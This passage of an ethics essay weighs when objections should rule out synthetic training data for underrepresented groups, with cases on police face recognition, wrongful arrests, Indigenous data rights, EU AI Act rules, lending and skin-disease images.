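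Training takes far more people and pictures. To match Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues' balanced training set with photographs, a developer would need 1,250 people from each of eight groups, with 50 pictures of each person, five times FHIBE's limit. In a community of 2,000 adults, well over half would have to take part. But the United States has more than two million Black women over 65, so a developer would need fewer than one in 1,600 of them. A group can be tiny in a dataset because nobody made an effort to include it. There are enough older Black women to photograph, and the obstacles are mostly money and trust.

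For a group that really is small, such as an Indigenous community of a few hundred people, photographing enough members to train a model would be a heavy burden, so the case for synthetic faces is much stronger. Photographing members for testing is more manageable, especially if developers share one set of pictures, as they can with FHIBE, so that each volunteer is asked only once. But the right to withdraw is harder to protect in such a small group. If ten of 40 volunteers left, the number of possible pairs of volunteers would fall from 780 to 435, and there might be nobody to replace them. Volunteers who knew this could feel obliged to stay, even if the terms allowed them to leave.

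## When an ethical objection rules a technique out

Pressure on volunteers to stay in a study is an ethical objection to it. A developer should try to reduce that pressure, but could reasonably accept some of it if the study prevented serious harm. If the developer threatened people to get their photographs, however, a more accurate model would not answer their objection. A disqualifying objection is one that rules out a technique no matter how accurate it is.

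A disqualifying objection removes a technique from the list before the developer compares the options. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" in 1974. If the developer instead treated every objection as a drawback to weigh against the benefits, a large enough benefit could justify any technique. Many people who accept side constraints make an exception for preventing a catastrophe, but raising accuracy by a few points would hardly qualify.

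Wang and colleagues write that ethical concerns can "constrain or even disqualify" a technique, but they do not say when an objection is enough to disqualify it. A constraint might require the developer to keep generated images private or have someone check them for caricatures. A technique should be ruled out only if no such constraint would remove the wrong.

### The harm of refusing

The opposing view is that refusing an effective remedy also harms the group. Suppose a model finds 60% of melanomas on dark skin, and generated images would raise this to 75%. Among 1,000 such patients, refusing the images would leave 150 more cancers undetected. Those patients could fairly complain that the developer had put concerns about the images ahead of their health.

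This argument is strongest when the model will go into use either way. Often the developer can also decide not to release it, which does little harm to patients who can see a dermatologist but a great deal to those who can't. The harm of refusing a technique also doesn't show that every objection can be outweighed. A surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling patient, even if someone else will die without it. But because refusing can do so much harm, anyone who wants to rule a technique out should be able to explain exactly what is wrong with it.

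The law already treats some generated images this way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies even if the images would make a model more accurate. It is narrow, however. It does not cover images of people who cannot be identified, and it allows some medical uses when a patient cannot consent. The conditions that critics of synthetic data propose are harder to define this precisely.

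### Historical wrongs and missing consent

One possible reason to rule a technique out is that its images repeat a recognized historical wrong, but they have to repeat what made it wrong, such as coercion or caricature, and not just look similar. A test based on resemblance alone could exclude a generated picture of a rash on a Black woman's bare back, which looks a little like Zealy's photographs of enslaved people. That would be odd, because nobody forced a woman to undress and the picture may help doctors treat patients with dark skin. The three-premise argument against unseen faces has the same difficulty with ordinary portraits. A technique can also wrong people in a new way. Researchers wronged transgender YouTubers by keeping their videos, whether or not anyone had done the same thing before.

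A lack of consent from the people in the source data might also rule a technique out. American states require hospitals to report cancer cases to a registry without asking each patient, because a registry that depended on permission could give misleading figures. If researchers trained a generator on those records to improve cancer care, the lack of individual consent would be a reason for strict safeguards but probably not for a ban.

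Deception and coercion are stronger grounds for ruling out a technique, because the developer profits from wronging particular people. But they rule out only the dataset obtained that way and whatever the developer made from it. Another developer could use the same technique with photographs from willing people.

### Who may speak for a group

A group's objection to a technique deserves weight, because its members may know of harms that a developer has missed, and because overriding them can itself be disrespectful. But a majority's objection may not be enough to rule the technique out. Suppose most Black adults in a survey object to generated pictures of skin disease, but most of those who have had skin cancer want them. If developers stopped making the pictures, the majority would lose little and the patients might lose a lot, so it seems wrong to let the majority decide for them.

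Indigenous peoples have developed some of the most detailed answers to the question of who should decide. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They give a people as a whole, not only its individual members, authority over data about that people.

The case of the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon, shows why individual consent may not be enough. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members, who understood that the research was about diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university returned the remaining samples and paid 41 members $700,000. Even if every donor had agreed to the migration study, its conclusions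 would have been about the whole tribe.

A group with authority over its data can also collect more of it. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days to build speech recognition. It keeps control of the recordings and limits their use to projects that benefit Māori.

Black women over 65 have no government that can sign or refuse an agreement for them, as a tribe usually does, so a developer has to choose whom to consult and may choose people likely to agree. *Real Risks of Fake Data* cites a five-level scale of participation, from telling people how their data is used to letting a citizen-led board decide, and critics who call some consultation "participation-washing". A survey avoids relying on a few hand-picked representatives, but a small one gives an imprecise estimate. If 24 of 40 randomly chosen members of a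 large group object, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of all members who object runs from about 45% to 74%, so the developer cannot be sure that a majority does.

Even a recognized government may not speak for everyone in the group. In 1939 the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico decided that men who married outside the tribe could pass membership to their children but women could not. Julia Martinez, whose children the rule excluded, challenged it. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her case against the tribe, largely out of respect for tribal self-government. There are good reasons for that respect, but Martinez's own government had ruled against the small intersectional group she belonged to, Santa Clara women who had married outsiders.

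A group's rejection of a technique is most persuasive when a small community has a fair way to make decisions and those most affected agree with the result. When opinion is divided, people who object cannot opt out of generated faces meant to represent their group, although they can decline to be photographed. A developer may then have to settle for conditions that many objectors could accept, such as a ban on selling the faces to the police.

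### When another method works as well

If reweighting serves older Black women as well as generated faces do, a developer has little reason to generate faces. This is a good way to choose between techniques, but it does not strictly rule one out. If reweighting stopped working, the developer would again have to weigh the ethical objection to generated faces against their benefits.

Whether an alternative is "less objectionable" also depends on the objection. Photographs of volunteers avoid any comparison with blackface, but taking part can be a heavy burden on a very small community. Someone worried mainly about caricature would prefer the photographs, while someone worried mainly about privacy might prefer generated faces. Collecting the photographs could also take years, during which the existing model would continue to work poorly for people in the group.

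With small groups, it is hard to show that two methods work equally well. If both find 80% of positives and each is tested on different people, a study would need about 800 positives per method for a good chance of showing that the less objectionable one is no more than five percentage points worse. With 8 positives, the answer depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof, as Himmelreich and colleagues found with fairness tests. It seems reasonable to put that burden on the developer who wants to use the more objectionable method, unless waiting for proof would put people in danger.

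### Refusing to be recognized

Wang and colleagues set aside objections to face recognition itself. Other critics begin there, and argue that a group should not want a better version of a system that others will use against it. The software developer Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, makes an argument with roughly four steps:

1. Governments and large companies control face recognition wherever it operates at a significant scale.
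2. The police will use it against Black people and will not let it be used to hold the police accountable.
3. Training data that includes more Black faces makes it more effective for that purpose.
4. Black people therefore have no reason to help, and may gain some temporary protection from being hard to recognize.

In support, Hassein cites Georgetown researchers' finding that half of American adults were already in a face-recognition database used by law enforcement. Baltimore police had also used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death in 2015. Hassein compares adding Black faces to a dataset with hiring Black police officers, who, in Hassein's view, have proved just as likely as white officers to be brutal. Hassein recommends banning police from using the technology and developing ways to fool it.

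Petty, in *Why Detroit Must Ban Facial Recognition*, describes living under such a system. Under Project Green Light, private businesses in Detroit installed cameras that gave police footage around the clock. During the pandemic, the city used the program to ticket people for breaking stay-at-home orders, with penalties of up to $1,000 or six months in jail. Petty would rather spend the money on street lighting and other services, and writes that Black communities "want to be seen, not watched". This is a strong case against the cameras, but the city might have issued many of those tickets without recognizing anyone's face, so the argument supports limits on surveillance in general as much as a ban on face recognition.

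In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, Stark (2019) argues that face recognition, which turns faces into numbers and compares them, cannot be separated from a long history of reducing people to measurable traits in order to rank them by race. Stark would therefore consider even a technically perfect system discriminatory. Like plutonium, face recognition might have a few tightly regulated uses, such as helping people with impaired vision, but Stark would ban it for almost everything else.

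The claim about numbers is the weakest part of Stark's case. A fingerprint scanner also turns part of the body into numbers, and a phone can compare two face embeddings without assigning its owner to a race. But Stark also argues, independently of any objection to measuring faces, that the risks are far greater than the benefits, and asks why anyone should use the technology "when other mechanisms will do as well".

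If these critics are right, their objection rules out much more than generated faces. A developer would also have to refuse to reweight the police system's training data or add photographs of willing, well-paid volunteers, because both would also make the system more effective. The AI Now Institute connects such efforts with "predatory inclusion", Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for supposedly inclusive programs that do marginalized people more harm than good. Generated faces may worsen the problem by making this kind of inclusion cheaper.

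### People whom the systems got wrong

People are going to jail because of facial recognition errors. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) links the technology to more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that a Tennessee woman is suing for $10 million after six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota.

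Hassein's hope of temporary protection depends on missed matches, whereas these people were harmed by false ones. A model that is bad at recognizing Black faces can make both mistakes, so it does not reliably hide anyone. Suppose the police photograph 1,000 protesters. An older model identifies 600 correctly and 100 wrongly, and a better one identifies 900 correctly and 20 wrongly. With the better model, 80 fewer protesters are mistaken for someone else, but the police learn the identities of another 300. Whether the protesters are better off depends on what the police do with the names.

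Robert Williams, the best-known victim of a false match, agrees with the critics. Detroit police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for nearly 30 hours after a system matched his old driver's license photograph to a blurry picture of a watch thief. Williams (2021) told Congress in *Testimony of Robert Williams* that he did not want anyone to think greater accuracy would solve the problem. He did not want his daughters' faces in a government database, or the police at their door for attending a protest. His lawyers argue in the ACLU's *Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart* that perfect face recognition would make a racist legal system "a more efficient tool of oppression".

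Better police work might also have prevented some of these arrests. In Robert Williams's case, the police showed a photo lineup to a security consultant who had not witnessed the theft and had seen only the same blurry footage. In 2025 New York police jailed Trevis Williams, a Black man who is 6 feet 2 and weighs 230 pounds, for more than two days, although he did not match the victim's description of the suspect (Atlanta Black Star's *‘Cannot Be Trusted’* (2025)).

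In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI match. The case concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a detective had arrested for check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that the detective's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads; if so, the policy did not protect him.

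Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, had more reason to want better recognition, because he lost access to his account in 2021 after the app's face checks repeatedly failed to match him. The EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* reports that he received a settlement after alleging discrimination, so no court decided whether the checks were discriminatory. Uber said that its checks include "robust human review". A more accurate model might have saved his job, but so might dropping the check. The app did not regularly ask him for selfies when he started in 2019, according to the BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

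Even searches for strangers can help an accused person. In 2022 a Florida public defender used Clearview AI, a face-search service sold mainly to the police, to find a witness to a fatal car crash. The witness confirmed that the defendant, Andrew Conlyn, had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the homicide charge. This contradicts the claim that such a system can only work against the people it might target, although the defense needed access to the system.

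The objection is therefore strongest against a particular use by a particular organization. It can rule out a contract to improve police searches without ruling out work on unlocking phones by face. This distinction is hard to maintain because the same model can do both tasks, so a developer who relies on it should restrict who may license the model.

### Synthetic data in European law

The European Union's AI Act limits the use of sensitive data about real people in bias correction. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. This sensitive data includes race, health, sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify someone.

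Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and moved its rules to a new Article 4a. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. The European Union's example is a tool that assesses applications for public permits. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended that the processing these rules cover remain limited to what is strictly necessary. The final text keeps that limit.

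A developer who relies on Article 4a must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. The developer must also record why other data would not have worked. This encourages developers to try synthetic data first, although many of the ethical objections are reasons to use photographs of real people who have agreed to take part. Article 4a does not require developers to check whether the synthetic data would caricature the group or whether the group would object to it.

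The conflict is smaller than it looks. Synthetic data has to correct the bias "effectively", and a developer could argue that generated faces that lower accuracy for everyone fail to do so. European privacy law separately allows developers to use sensitive data with a person's explicit consent, so a dataset of willing volunteers should not need Article 4a. The new provision for other AI systems does not require developers to look for bias, so some can avoid the question by doing nothing, which may be worse for a small group than using either synthetic or real data.

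A developer may need sensitive data about real members of a group to generate realistic synthetic members, or to check that they are realistic. If developers are not allowed to share that data, each may have to collect its own, which increases the burden on small groups. Methods that exchange only summary statistics, such as SureMap, could avoid some of this, but averages for eight people may still reveal something about individuals.

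### Loan records

For the 40 loan applicants, few of the objections seem disqualifying, since interpolated records do not caricature anyone. The applicants did not agree to this use of their records, but the purpose is to stop the lender from wrongly refusing people like them. The stronger reason to avoid synthetic records is that weighting the existing records or changing the cut-off often works about as well.

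In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids lenders to consider race or sex when deciding whether to grant credit. A lower cut-off for Black women would therefore probably be illegal, even where it was the simplest and most transparent correction. Lenders may prefer to change the training data instead, although it is less clear whether the law allows group-based weights or synthetic records.

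The purpose of the loans can also rule out a technique. Taylor's *Race for Profit* (2019) describes how, around 1970, lenders and real-estate agents sought out poor Black women as buyers of dilapidated houses, partly because they were likely to default. Federal mortgage insurance could make foreclosure profitable. If a lender wanted to find more older Black women for loans like those, making its model more accurate for them would help the lender exploit them, so even simple reweighting would be wrong.

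### Skin disease on darker skin

Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs often used to train models that recognize skin disease, has 7,755 pictures of the two lightest of six skin types and only 2,168 of the two darkest. Luke Sagers, James Diao and colleagues generated 458,920 pictures of skin disease and tested whether adding them to real photographs improved a model (*Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models*, 2023). The generated pictures helped when real photographs were scarce, but the gains leveled off at about ten generated pictures for each real one, and adding more real photographs helped much more. If the same ratio held for a group with 40 photographs, generating more than about 400 would help little.

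Real photographs can help a lot here. Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues reported in 2022 that several models performed worse on dark skin than on light skin, and that further training on a varied set of only 656 images closed the gap. Hospitals can ask patients for such pictures, and patients have an obvious interest in the result.

For some diseases, there may be too few patients to ask. Melanoma, for example, develops in about one in 1,000 Black Americans, compared with about one in 33 white Americans. Generated pictures are easiest to justify in such cases because they usually show a patch of skin rather than a face, and better diagnosis would help the people they represent.

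The main danger is medical, because the generated pictures could teach a model to look for the wrong signs. On darker skin, melanoma often appears on the palms or soles or under the nails, but a generator might copy a mole from a white patient's back and darken the skin around it. Dermatologists should therefore check the pictures, and the developer should test the model on real patients with dark skin. If those tests showed an improvement, refusing the pictures because of a resemblance to blackface would be hard to justify.

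### Faces for police recognition

The technical benefits of using generated faces for a police system are uncertain, because in several experiments balanced synthetic faces narrowed the gap between groups but made recognition worse for everyone. If better generators solved that problem, Hassein's objection would become more pressing, because the police would have a more effective system.

Hassein's second step is decisive here. If the police will mainly use the system to watch and punish Black people unfairly, a developer should not improve it, whether with generated faces or consenting volunteers. A developer who rejects that step still needs evidence about the particular department, such as whether its officers check matches independently and whether it searches for people at protests. A record of arrests based only on matches would be a good reason to refuse.

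Using generated faces only to test the system is easier to defend, because a test leaves the system unchanged unless the vendor uses the results to improve it.

Critics also disagree about what would be acceptable. *Racial Disparities in Facial Recognition Technology Use in Policing* includes Wildgen's interview with Petty, who still wanted a ban but had reluctantly concluded that most predominantly Black cities were unlikely to adopt one, especially those struggling with crime. Petty would settle for a moratorium until racial disparities end, which would require people to both build and use the technology without discrimination. Hassein's argument leaves less room for this compromise, because it would apply even to a system that made no errors.

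### Generated images of transgender people

Generated images could spare transgender people from having their videos copied, but making them requires a choice about what a transgender person looks like, and many look no different from anyone else. *Stereotypes and Smut*, by Eddie Ungless, Björn Ross and Anne Lauscher (2023), compared the images three generators produced from prompts naming different gender identities. The generators showed people with some identities as less human, more stereotyped and more sexualized. In the researchers' survey and interviews, people with these identities largely rejected simple filters for offensive content. They asked for carefully chosen training data and a role for the community in developing the generators.

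More pictures may not fix the underlying problem either. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues found in 2019 that commercial services correctly labeled about 98% of cisgender women and men, compared with 87% of trans women and 71% of trans men. The services mislabeled every nonbinary person because they offered only "male" and "female" as labels. Generating nonbinary faces could not have corrected that without a change to the labels. In 2020 Google removed gender labels from one of its image-recognition services, a simpler remedy that didn't require anyone's picture.

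A model designed to detect whether strangers are transgender would be objectionable no matter where its training images came from, because its users could expose people who have good reasons for privacy. Training it on generated faces would protect the people whose photos would otherwise be used, but the model would still endanger the people it was used on. It would also harm people it wrongly labeled as transgender.

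Checking a customer's identity after a gender transition is a more legitimate purpose. A bank's system may fail to match the customer's current face with an old photograph, and training it on generated before-and-after pairs of faces might help. But the bank could confirm their identity in another way and let them replace the old photograph, which would solve the problem without training a model to recognize people across a transition.
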